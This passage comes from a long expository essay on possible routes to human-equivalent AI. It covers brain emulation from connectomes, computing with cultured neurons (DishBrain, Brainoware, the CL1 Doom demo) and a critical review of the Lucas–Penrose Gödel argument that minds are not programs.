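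In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's entire wiring diagram, or connectome, as the layout of a neural network. They trained the network to control a simulated body, and it performed several kinds of movement stably. If a brain's wiring turns out to be a good layout for a trainable network, engineers could use it without accurately emulating the brain. But after this kind of training, the network may not work the way the fly's brain does.

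### From flies to people

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex. The tissue has about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly has. The researchers had also recorded about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it was alive, so they could compare what neurons did with how they were connected. But software did most of the tracing, and by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibers that carry neurons' signals.

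| Animal | Neurons | Human neurons for each one | How much of the brain has a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 285 million | All |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 610,000 | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1,200 | About 0.2 percent |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | About a millionth |

The human sample is also about a cubic millimeter. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The true cost with the same methods would be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace, but better tracing software and cheaper microscopes could lower it a great deal. The images of one human brain would take up at least 2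 zettabytes, or 2 billion one-terabyte drives, though new methods can compress such images up to 128 times.

Computing power is less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would take about 10^14 operations a second. A human brain would take 1,200 times as many, or about 10^17, the same as Bostrom's estimate in 1998. A single modern chip is fast enough to simulate the mouse brain but lacks the one or two terabytes of memory the model needs.

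The shortage of data about what neurons do is more serious. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, let alone every spike. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, light scatters too much for microscopes to resolve individual neurons deep in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning in small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behavior, then applying those rules to larger brains whose activity nobody can fully record. No one yet knows whether rules from a worm or fly will work for a mouse.

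### Can one part be copied alone?

An AI developer might not need to copy a whole brain. Today's models are bad at storing long-term memories, for example, so a copied hippocampus might be very useful. But brain areas depend on one another, so a copy of one area would need something to replace the signals it normally gets from the others.

A model of one piece of cortex is awkward to build because it lacks the signals that the rest of the brain would send. The Blue Brain Project modeled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in detail and had to inject random noise to replace those signals. The Allen Institute modeled a column of about 52,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and imitated the signals arriving from the eyes. It also surrounded the column with 179,000 simpler neurons to prevent strange behavior at the edges. A later study found that some of the Allen model's responses did not match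 recordings, and improved the match partly by adding feedback connections.

Fly researchers have had the same trouble, because FlyWire's map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a map of both together. A member of the team told Neuroscience News, in *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*, that until you can connect the two, "it's hard to understand how information moves between the brain and the body".

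Still, some parts can work without the rest of the brain. NeuroMechFly used Lappalainen's visual model to let its simulated fly follow another fly. This was possible because people know what the visual system's output means. The hippocampal prosthesis didn't require such knowledge, but it was connected to the brain it had learned from, which could already use the signals.

A hippocampus copied into a language model would have neither advantage. It would need inputs in the form of spike patterns it can use, and the language model would need to be able to use its outputs. Engineers could train a network to translate in both directions, but Brunton's worm-brained fly shows that such training can succeed even when the copied part is useless. They would need to compare the copied hippocampus with a plain memory, as they would for a borrowed principle, and also with a random network.

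### Improving a copy that nobody understands

A faithful emulation of a whole person would already be human-equivalent, so it would not have to improve. But a copy of a simpler brain, or of part of a brain, would have to improve to reach human level, and a seed AI is supposed to improve itself by understanding its own design. A connectome, the map of a brain's neural connections, doesn't provide that understanding, and a human one would include at least a hundred trillion synapses.

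Researchers can do things to a simulated copy of a brain that they can't do to the brain itself. They can save the copy, change one synapse, run it, and then restore the saved version exactly. They can also record every neuron at once for as long as they like. Silencing each of a fly's 140,000 neurons in turn would be an enormous project with living flies, but in a simulation it mostly takes computer time. Nobody can safely switch single neurons on and off in living people.

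Researchers have already learned about circuits this way. Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons in the model to find ones that might be important for feeding, then checked them in flies. When researchers removed either the electrical connections between BAAIWorm's neurons or the neurons' fine branches, the network's activity broke down and the simulated worm could no longer move forward properly.

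An engineer could also improve a copied circuit by evolutionary search, without understanding it, but a slow simulation limits how many changes the engineer can try. Targeted experiments should be more efficient. If they succeed, the engineer will have learned how the circuit works and may be able to write a simpler program that does the same job without copying the brain.

All of this depends on the copy being accurate in the respects that matter. Experiments on an inaccurate model give precise but wrong answers about the brain, so researchers have to repeat at least some of them on living animals. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed thousands of hours of such experiments on the worm, stimulating its neurons to work out how each one responds to its inputs.

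## Computing with living neurons

Copying a brain circuit into code is hard mainly because someone has to find out how each neuron behaves. Engineers who build with real neurons can skip that step because the cells already have the right chemistry, including the parts nobody has measured. The Uncertain Future mentioned "living neurons in a vat" as an alternative to programming an AI on ordinary chips.

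The neurons come from the brains of mouse embryos, or from human blood or skin cells that technicians turn into stem cells and then into neurons. They grow on a chip covered with tiny electrodes and connect to one another on their own. An electrode can deliver a small pulse that makes nearby neurons fire, and it can detect when they fire. To compute with a culture, engineers need one rule for turning information into pulses and another for turning the neurons' firing into an output. For the culture to learn, they also need to give it feedback that depends on what it did.

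The idea predates the recent publicity. In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) traces it to Steve Potter's lab at Georgia Tech, which began building robots controlled by cultured rat neurons around 1999. In 2004, Thomas DeMarse of the University of Florida used 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated F-22 fighter.

### DishBrain

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures of roughly a million cells to a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle moves up and down to hit a ball. Their system, DishBrain, works like this:

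1. Pulses at eight electrodes represent the ball. Its height determines which electrode is active, and its distance across the screen determines the rate, from 4 to 40 pulses a second.
2. Software compares the activity in regions of the chip assigned to "up" and "down" and moves the paddle accordingly.
3. If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes deliver the same regular burst for a tenth of a second.
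4. If it misses, the electrodes deliver random pulses for four seconds. The ball then starts again in a random direction.

Juice or points can't reward a dish of neurons, so the team needed another kind of reward. They relied on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper. It holds that neural systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If that is right, random pulses should work as a punishment and regular ones as a reward.

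The main experiment compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the last fifteen, over 399 sessions. It used nine mouse cultures, eleven human cultures and three kinds of control: chips with no cells, living cultures that controlled the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulation driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received information and feedback got better at returning the ball. The human cultures began worse than the empty chips and ended slightly better than the mouse cultures.

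In another 486 sessions, the team varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual pulses, others got silence after a miss, and for a third group the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session, so information about the ball's position was not enough to produce improvement.

The improvement was real but small. Kagan and colleagues defined a long rally as more than three hits in a row, and in the last fifteen minutes the human cell cultures did not have significantly more long rallies than the empty chips. The cultures also seemed to start learning from scratch at every session. The team had expected this, because cells from the cortex do not specialize in long-term memory.

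The experiment is also weaker evidence for Friston's theory than for learning. The team points out that regular pulses might strengthen the connections that were active just before them, while random pulses disrupt them. This would be a form of Hebbian learning, which requires no drive towards predictability. The pattern of stimulation also differed between conditions, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of feedback.

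DishBrain's software used fixed rules during play to turn the ball's position into pulses and the cells' spikes into movement. This is a great advantage of the experiment, because it means the software could not have learned the game for the cells.

### The argument over "sentience"

Thirty researchers protested against the paper's title. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the paper's central claim that a single layer of cortical neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior". When the original paper came out, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the results interesting and important, but described them as "simple" circuit responses rather than science-fiction intelligence in a dish.

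The paper defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had chosen the word to make a modest technical claim, and that the literature contains at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They now recommend that papers in this field include glossaries. But by their definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room is also sentient. Most people use the word for the ability to feel, which the experiment did not test.

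For human equivalence, what matters is how well the cells can learn.

### Comparison with software

Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compared DishBrain's cultures with three standard programs that learn from rewards, including the algorithm behind DeepMind's Atari player. A culture played about 69 rallies in a session, so each program had 70 rallies to learn from. The team ran each program 150 times with different random starting weights. In the last fifteen minutes, the cultures' rallies were longer on average than the programs', and only the cultures' average had risen significantly.

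The paper is peer-reviewed, but most of its authors work for Cortical Labs, the Australian company that developed DishBrain. Some of its choices also handicapped the software. In one version, the program received only the change in the ball's and paddle's positions since the previous frame, which is enough to work out how the ball is moving but not where it is. The networks in that version also had no hidden layers, which limited them to very simple strategies. The three algorithms are known to learn slowly, and another that the team tried, based on Friston's ideas, learned faster.

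After tens of thousands of rallies, all three standard programs overtook the cultures. At a culture's pace, 10,000 rallies would take about 48 hours of play, but a computer can play much faster and keep everything it learns. A culture that has to relearn the game every session would gain little from the extra practice.

The cultures learned a little from very little experience, which is worth investigating, but the experiment does not show that they can learn anything difficult.

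### Brainoware and trained readouts

Engineers can also get useful work from neurons without teaching them anything. In reservoir computing, they send signals into a complicated system, called the reservoir, and train only the software that interprets its response. In the simplest case, the output is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is the activity at one electrode and the computer chooses the weights w that give the best answers.

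With a reservoir, a weighted sum can solve problems that it cannot solve from the inputs alone. Suppose two inputs, A and B, are each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of A and B gives the right answer in all four cases. But if the reservoir contains a neuron, C, that fires only when both inputs are 1, then A + B − 2C works every time. Nobody has to design C, because in a large enough tangle of neurons some will probably respond this way, and training gives their signals the right weights.

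In 2023 Feng Guo of Indiana University and his colleagues introduced Brainoware, whose reservoir is a brain organoid, a small three-dimensional clump of brain tissue grown from stem cells. With a trained readout, Brainoware learned to tell which of eight men was pronouncing a Japanese vowel, and was right about 78 percent of the time.

Guessing would be right about one time in eight, but some of the system's accuracy is due to the readout. Khajehnejad and colleagues observe that improvements in this kind of work usually come from the trained readout, whether or not the cells have changed. The reservoir does not have to be alive. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a bucket of water. They turned recordings of speech into ripples, filmed the surface, and trained a simple readout to distinguish the words "zero" and "one".

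Researchers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln have since tried reservoir computing on a commercial neuron chip. According to Yeni Akit's Turkish-language report *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, their preprint of September 2026 found that the cells can combine signals nonlinearly and briefly retain information about earlier ones. The team also trained the system to play Mario Kart. Training the readout took minutes, whereas training the neurons themselves for the whole task could take days.

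In unpublished work, the same system could still play Mario Kart after training on other tasks. With a reservoir, remembering a game mostly means saving the readout's weights, which is easy. But the saved weights work only if the neurons keep responding in much the same way, so the result would still be useful evidence that they do.

### The CL1 and Doom

The chip in Nebraska was a CL1, which Cortical Labs began selling in 2025. It costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that each unit can hold about 800,000 neurons and keep them alive for up to six months. The company says it has about 40 customers who own a CL1 or pay for remote access.

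In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Their character wandered the corridors, fired at enemies and died often. This was a demonstration, not a published experiment, but Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the system, made his code public.

Cole's system has far more learning software than DishBrain. A neural network called the encoder takes the game as input and sets the pulses sent to the cells, including their strength, frequency and location. The cells fire, and a decoder turns the number of spikes into actions. A standard reward-learning algorithm trains the encoder and the decoder on ordinary chips. The cells get feedback too, so any of the three parts could be learning to play.

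Cole warns in his notes, *doom-neuron*, that a more complicated decoder tends to start making the decisions itself, so he used one whose output is just a weighted sum of the spikes. When he replaced the spikes with random numbers or zeros, the system stopped learning. He concluded that the cells were doing the learning.

This doesn't follow. If the cells merely fired wherever the encoder stimulated them, they would only be passing signals between the encoder and the decoder, which were both learning to play. Taking the cells out of the loop would then stop the learning even if the cells had learned nothing. Cole also reports that the system kept improving after he froze the encoder. This is better evidence, but his default settings let the decoder keep learning.

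Buntz ran Cole's code 601 times without living neurons. In the 451 runs on a powerful cloud computer, the player reached a modest score 27 percent of the time when the decoder received its normal signal, 7 percent with random noise and 8 percent with silence. The player never killed an enemy. Buntz took the difference as a sign that the decoder was not playing by itself, while admitting that software alone can't show whether neurons learn. But the result undermines Cole's test, because a system without neurons passed it.

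Scientific American reports that the hybrid did better than the learning algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells contributed something. Testing whether the cells learned would require comparing them with a substitute that passes signals along in a similar way but cannot change.

| System | Turning input into pulses | Turning spikes into output | Did the cells learn the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
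| DishBrain | Fixed rule | Fixed rule | Yes, a little, within a session |
| Brainoware | Fixed rule | Trained software | Unclear |
| Doom | Trained software | Trained software | Unclear |

Cortical Labs' advertising goes well beyond this evidence. The company says on its website that its neural systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". The cultures in the Pong experiments learned from little data, but did not master the game.

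The claim about energy is based largely on the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Guo estimates that a silicon system with similar computing power would use at least a million times as much. But a small culture of neurons can't do what a brain does, and a fair comparison would have to include the energy used by its life support and by the computers that run its encoder and decoder.

### As many neurons as a bee

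In August 2026 IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reported that a rack in Singapore held 16 million human neurons. That would be twenty CL1 units at full capacity, and iDNES.cz's *Firma staví datacentra z živých lidských mozkových buněk* says the company planned to start with twenty there. It hopes to expand to a thousand units, which could hold 800 million neurons, less than 1 percent of the number in a human brain. Matching the brain's 86 billion would take about 107,500 units, which would cost $3.8 billion at the list price, and the cells would need replacing twice a year.

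That is a lot of money, but AI companies spend more on data centers. The number of neurons is not the main obstacle. iDNES.cz points out that a CL1 with 200,000 neurons has nearly as many as a small mining bee, which has about 234,000. The bee can fly, find flowers, dig a nest and get home, while the culture needs a great deal of software to play Doom even badly.

The difference is organization. A bee's neurons form specialized regions with specific connections between them, while a culture is a single layer of cells that have connected more or less at random. Organoids have more structure, but without blood vessels they can't grow much beyond a few millimeters before the cells in the middle die. Organoids also lack the senses and the other brain regions that a developing cortex depends on.

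Every human neuron in the dish contains the whole human genome and already carries out the chemistry that a program for growing a brain would have to simulate. But the genome's wiring rules only work properly when each cell gets the right signals from its neighbors at the right time. The only known way to provide all those signals is to let an embryo develop into a person.

Even a well-organized culture would need to be taught, like Turing's child machine, and whatever it learned would be lost when it died. Six months is not long for that teaching, and in one of the methods Kagan and colleagues used, human cells took about 80 days just to become active enough for the experiments.

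Cultures also vary. In DishBrain, a culture did no better than the controls when activity in its two motor regions was too uneven. Khajehnejad and colleagues found that cells settle in different places and different groups become active in each culture, so an electrode that carries useful signals in one may be nearly silent in the next. They list long-term stability and reproducibility among the unsolved engineering problems.

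### Could a neuron-based system improve itself?

Nobody can read the connections in a culture of neurons the way a seed AI was supposed to read its own code. DishBrain's chip recorded from 1,024 channels, about one for every thousand cells, and could not measure the strength of a single synapse, let alone set it to a chosen value.

This may matter less than it seems, because today's language models don't improve by rewriting their own weights either. People and agents improve the training method for the next model. Similarly, a neuron-based system could work out better ways to grow and teach cultures, then apply them to fresh cells.

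The greater loss is the ability to copy a trained system. A company can train a language model once and run thousands of identical copies, but each new culture has to grow and learn for itself, and will turn out somewhat different. This makes experiments slow and hard to interpret. If a new culture does better than the last, the reason could be the improved method or a luckier arrangement of cells, and researchers would have to grow many cultures to find out.

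The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own Python code, went through 80 rounds of changes in about two weeks. If human neurons had to mature for 80 days in each round, 80 rounds would take more than 17 years. A faster method, in which cells can become active after 14 days, would still take about three years. A neuron-based system might have a gain ratio above 1, but each round would take so long that people working on ordinary software would probably reach human-equivalent AI first. Neurons also can't run faster than they do in a brain, so the system would lack the speed advantage that Hall expected.

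One reply is that a hybrid could use software for the parts that need improving. The cells would do what they are good at, perhaps learning quickly from a few examples, while the system redesigned its encoder, decoder and teaching methods. Cole's Doom player is already built this way, and a coding agent could edit its software today.

A hybrid of this kind could improve itself, but the improvements would accumulate in the software, and the cells might have less and less to do. Even in a simple game, Cole had to work to stop his decoder from taking over. Any work left to the cells would also limit the speed of the whole system. And when the cells died, the software would have to adapt to new ones.

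The hybrid is therefore worth building only if neurons can do something that software can't do, or can't do as efficiently. Two possible advantages are learning from few examples and using little energy, though so far the evidence for both comes mostly from whole brains. The case for the hybrid would be much stronger if Penrose were right that the brain uses physics no program can reproduce, because living neurons might then be the only available parts that use it.

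## The Gödel argument that minds are not programs

Penrose argues from mathematical logic, not from the study of neurons, that people can do something no program can. His argument starts from Gödel's theorem, which shows that there are true statements a formal system for arithmetic can't prove. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that people can recognize the truth of these statements, and so can't be machines. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If either version is right, premise 2 fails for ordinary computers.

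### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, S(x) means the number after x, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two axioms:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts by substituting S(0) for x and 0 for y in the second axiom, which gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). By the first axiom, S(0) + 0 is S(0), so the sum is S(S(0)), or 2. Checking this proof doesn't require understanding numbers, so a computer can do it. A computer could also print all the system's theorems one after another.

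Conversely, if a program accepts some statements and not others, there is a formal system whose theorems are the statements it accepts and whatever follows from them. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that without this result, Gödel's theorems would have no bearing on computers.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel's first theorem, in a slightly strengthened form, is that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. His second theorem is that such a system can't prove its own consistency. Both theorems apply to Peano arithmetic and to the strongest systems mathematicians use.

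To prove the first theorem for a system F, Gödel constructed a statement about F that is also a statement about numbers:

1. Give every symbol a number, and use prime numbers to combine them. If "0" is 1 and "=" is 2, the formula 0 = 0 gets the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from it. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too.
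2. Checking a proof is now a calculation. "No number is the number of a proof of formula n" is therefore a statement of arithmetic, and F can express it.
3. Some formulas have a blank, such as "x is even". For any formula with a blank, let n be its number and let d(n) be the number of the formula that results from putting n in the blank.
4. Take the formula "there is no proof in F of formula d(x)", and call its number k. Put k in the blank. The result, G, is "there is no proof in F of formula d(k)". But formula d(k) is G itself.

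So G is true exactly when F can't prove G. Suppose F did prove G. The proof would have a number, and F could prove by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. That would disprove G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true. G is called the Gödel sentence of F.

This reasoning can also be carried out in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, which we know it can't. So a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

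G is the same kind of statement as Goldbach's conjecture, since each is true if a certain search never ends. For G, the search is through all of F's proofs for a proof of G. Penrose calls a statement that a particular program never stops a P-sentence.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

In the first person, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the mathematics I can establish.
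2. I can see that F is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, so I can see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
4. F can't prove its Gödel sentence.
5. Therefore I can establish something that F can't, and F doesn't capture my ability after all.

F could be any formal system, so no program captures my ability either.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, described the argument as a game. His opponent has to produce a definite machine that is supposed to equal the mind, and Lucas finds a truth the machine can't prove. If his opponent adds that truth to the axioms, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that automatically adds one Gödel sentence after another has a Gödel sentence outside that infinite series, because it follows a definite rule for adding them.

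Turing considered this line of thought in 1950 and replied that a person can beat only one machine at a time, not all of them at once. Lucas answered that one at a time is enough, because anyone who claims that the mind is a machine must mean a particular machine. This is a good answer as long as Lucas can beat every machine.

Penrose's 1989 version has much the same steps, but he drew conclusions from it that go well beyond logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, these include the claim that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. In 1994 he stated the logical part more carefully, as the claim that mathematicians don't discover truths by using a "knowably sound algorithm". Many of his critics accept this but disagree with him about whether mathematicians could be using a sound algorithm without being able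 to know that it is sound.

### Could anyone see that F is sound?

Hilary Putnam made the basic objection in 1960, before Lucas published, in reply to a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. I can prove that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but F can prove this conditional too. To prove something F cannot, I would have to know that F is consistent, and Gödel's theorem doesn't give me that knowledge.

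For Peano arithmetic, most mathematicians would say they do know. But F is supposed to capture everything I can establish, and it might be as complicated as my brain. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Gödel's theorems leave open the possibility that I am a machine but can't find out which one.

It can be very hard to tell whether even a short system is consistent. The Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner gives an example in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018). Take Peano arithmetic and add the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, as an extra axiom. The new system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so anyone who could see whether it is consistent could settle the hypothesis. If Lucas replied that an ideal mathematician could do this for every system, he would be assuming what he set out to prove, because a general ability to recognize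 consistency is already non-computable.

Penrose tried to defend premise 2 by arguing that I can check F piece by piece. If F captures my reasoning, he argued, I must accept each of its axioms, and I would hardly rely on rules that seemed doubtful to me. Chalmers objects that F could be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". A matching system of axioms and rules exists, but one of its rules might be about as complicated as the entire simulation. I could use such a rule all my life without being able to see that it is valid. Similarly, nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network's billions of weights whether all its answers in arithmetic will be right.

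Discovering F by studying my own brain wouldn't help. Chalmers points out that I would be using my eyes and instruments as well as my mathematical reasoning. F plus some laboratory results can, without contradiction, establish what F alone can't.

In his reply to Chalmers and eight other critics, Penrose (1996) admitted it is logically possible that mathematicians use an algorithm whose soundness nobody can know, but he found this very implausible. Mathematicians think they are following ideas they understand, and he saw no reason to believe they are really obeying rules nobody could fathom. He also doubted that such an algorithm could have evolved, because it would have to handle questions beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and our ancestors' survival never depended on those.

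These replies only make the denial of premise 2 seem unlikely, which isn't enough for a proof. The point about evolution isn't very strong either. Our ancestors' survival didn't depend on chess, but people can play it. Penrose himself thinks evolution favored a general ability to understand, which turned out to be useful for mathematics. A computable general ability could have turned out to be useful in the same way.

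### Mathematicians who make mistakes

Gödel's theorems apply only to consistent systems, and people often contradict themselves. Turing remarked in a 1947 lecture that theorems like these don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible. People make mistakes, so a human-equivalent AI doesn't have to be infallible.

Mathematicians have made serious mistakes. Alfred Kempe's published proof of the four-color theorem was wrong, and Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of mathematics was inconsistent. Penrose replies that such mistakes are correctable, and that he is interested in what people can see to be true in principle, given enough time and care. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were unsound even in this ideal sense, most of science would collapse with it.

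Chalmers also prefers not to rest his reply to Penrose on human error. If the argument's only flaw were its assumption that we are sound, then no sound system could do all the arithmetic we can, and part of our ability would somehow depend on our being unsound. He finds this hard to believe.

Penrose defends the argument by applying it to an ideal mathematician instead of real ones. He recognizes that real mathematicians might still be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He grants that this possibility may not sound unreasonable, but wonders how programs could approach an ideal that is beyond computation.

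A simple program can eventually reach the right answer about whether any other program halts, although the halting problem is non-computable. It runs all other programs side by side, a step at a time, guesses that each will run forever, and changes its answer if it sees one stop. While a program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the answer is final. So a machine that corrects its mistakes can get closer and closer to a standard that no machine could meet without making mistakes.

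Lucas had discussed a somewhat similar machine, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers. It would adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that it might adopt the negation of its own Gödel sentence, which is false but never leads to a contradiction. If the programmers gave it rules to prevent this, he thought he could construct a Gödel sentence for those rules too. But a machine that withdraws some of its claims need not match any formal system. The guessing program's final answers don't match one, because no formal system can prove all the true P-sentences and no false ones.

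### The revised argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose looked for an argument that wouldn't require anyone to inspect F. Here "I am F" is short for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that people can in principle use":

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I trust my methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, the extra assumption is true, so F′ is sound too.
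4. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just worked this out from the assumption "I am F", using my ordinary powers of reasoning. F is supposed to capture those powers, and F′ has the assumption as well, so F′ should be able to prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

I don't need to understand F, because its soundness follows from my confidence in myself. Penrose presented the idea partly as a conversation between a brilliant robot mathematician, MJC, and the man who designed it. The designer knows the procedures that produced the robot, even if the result is too complicated for anyone to understand. When MJC considers what this origin implies, it decides that God must have slipped a divine algorithm into its workings, and goes mad.

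Chalmers thought this argument much better than the first and complained that most commentators had missed it. He concluded that its weak point is step 2. According to Chalmers, a reasoner who is certain of being consistent falls into contradiction whether or not it is a program. His proof, which adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb, uses a statement much like Gödel's:

G: I do not believe G.

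G is the statement "I don't believe G." Suppose that I can do arithmetic, that I know I can draw simple logical conclusions, and that when I believe something, I believe that I believe it. If I believed G, I would believe both that I don't believe it and that I do, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. But I am certain that they are consistent, so I conclude that I don't believe G. Since that is what G states, I have proved G and now believe it, which makes my beliefs inconsistent.

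This proof doesn't depend on my being a program, so Chalmers blames the contradiction in Penrose's argument on step 2, not on the supposition that I am F. Perhaps we are sound, but we can't be certain of it in the way we are certain of a theorem.

Penrose replied that the trouble comes from letting a reasoner make claims about anything, whereas his argument needs only claims about P-sentences. He imagined a reasoner that accepts every true P-sentence and no other sentences. It can believe in its own soundness without contradiction because it never has to judge "I do not believe G", which isn't a P-sentence.

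This shows that confidence in oneself isn't always contradictory, which is a fair answer to part of Chalmers's objection. But Penrose's reasoner can't be a program, since no program can pick out all the true P-sentences. If it were a program and could identify itself, "I do not believe G" would mean that a particular program never prints G. That is a P-sentence, so the contradiction would return. Penrose can take this as a sign that we are not programs, or, if we are programs, it can be taken as a sign that we lack the kind of certainty about ourselves that step 2 requires. Mathematicians rightly trust their methods, but it doesn't follow that they could prove those methods sound.

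### What can be proved about minds and machines

Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever solve, or possibly both.

Suppose that some formal system proves exactly what people could in principle prove, and that all of it is true. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, the system can't prove some true statement. People can't prove that statement either, since they can prove only what the system proves. They also can't disprove it, because it is true and they can prove only true things. So whether the statement is true is a problem that people can never solve.

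Gödel believed that the mind does surpass every machine, but he didn't think he had proved it. Koellner set out to discover whether anybody could. He used a formal theory called EAT, which has axioms about truth, about what formal systems can prove, and about what an ideal mathematician can prove. To give Lucas and Penrose every chance, he made the ideal mathematician extremely capable. She knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's either-or claim is a theorem of EAT. Koellner then reports what happens when the theory includes one of three claims about her being a machine:

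| Claim | Result in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some program proves exactly what she can prove | No contradiction |
| She knows that some program does | No contradiction |
| She knows of a particular program that it does | Contradiction |

William Reinhardt proved the first and last results, and Timothy Carlson proved the second. The ideal mathematician could therefore be a program, and could even know that she was one, as long as she didn't know which one. Benacerraf's suggestion was right, at least under these axioms. Koellner thinks the axioms cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed. If he is right, repairing their argument requires a new assumption.

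EAT also allows the ideal mathematician some confidence in herself, since for each statement, she knows that if she can prove it, it is true. This doesn't lead to Chalmers's contradiction because his statement G can't be written in the language of EAT.

Penrose's revised argument needs a richer language, in which statements about truth and provability can refer to statements of the same kind. Such a language makes it easy to write paradoxes like "this sentence is false". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that without restrictions the argument's premises seem inconsistent. The usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a believer in thinking machines need not accept. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly. It describes a theory in which Penrose's general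 strategy works, but only because of a feature it calls pathological.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner tested Penrose's argument in DTK, a theory that avoids paradoxes by treating some statements as indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. He found the argument invalid there. Gödel's either-or claim is still provable in DTK, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted. Gödel had hoped that a good solution to the paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner gives reasons to doubt that any other plausible theory of truth would do better than DTK.

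Koellner objects to two steps in Penrose's argument that treat indeterminate statements as definitely true. Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan defend both steps in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, arguing that the statements can be read as being about arithmetic only.

Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, also prove that, in DTK, every formal system differs from the ideal human mind in at least one of three ways. The system may fail to prove some arithmetic that the mind can know, fail to prove something the mind can know that isn't purely mathematical, or prove some arithmetic that the mind can't know. Corradini and Galvan take this to show that the mind is not a machine. But the result leaves open that a machine could be better than people at mathematics, although people could then never know that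 the machine was consistent. Someone who wants a machine to do mathematicians' work would have no reason to object to that difference.

### From ideal mathematicians to human work

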